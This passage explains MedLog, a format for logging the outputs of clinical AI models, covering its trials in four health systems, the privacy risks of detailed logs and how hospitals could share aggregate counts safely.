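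Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four health systems in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam, which each produced between 3,406 and 2.9 million records. The trials show that the format is practical, but they do not test pooling records across health systems because each system logged a different model. A hospital can start logging without the vendor's cooperation, but comparisons between hospitals need common interfaces that vendors would have to support.

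Detailed logs also create risks because they contain information about patients and staff. An attacker could use them to work out whose records were used to train a model, or to copy the model. Noori and colleagues suggest storing references to data instead of the data itself, and using methods that let hospitals analyse their records jointly without exchanging them.

For many purposes, it would be enough for each hospital to share a table with the number of stays and events for each model version, score band and patient group. The hospitals would have to agree on one definition of the event and keep each site's figures separate, because an average across sites would hide differences like those between the nine hospitals that used Epic's first sepsis model. They would also have to merge very small groups before sharing, since a count of one or two can identify a patient.
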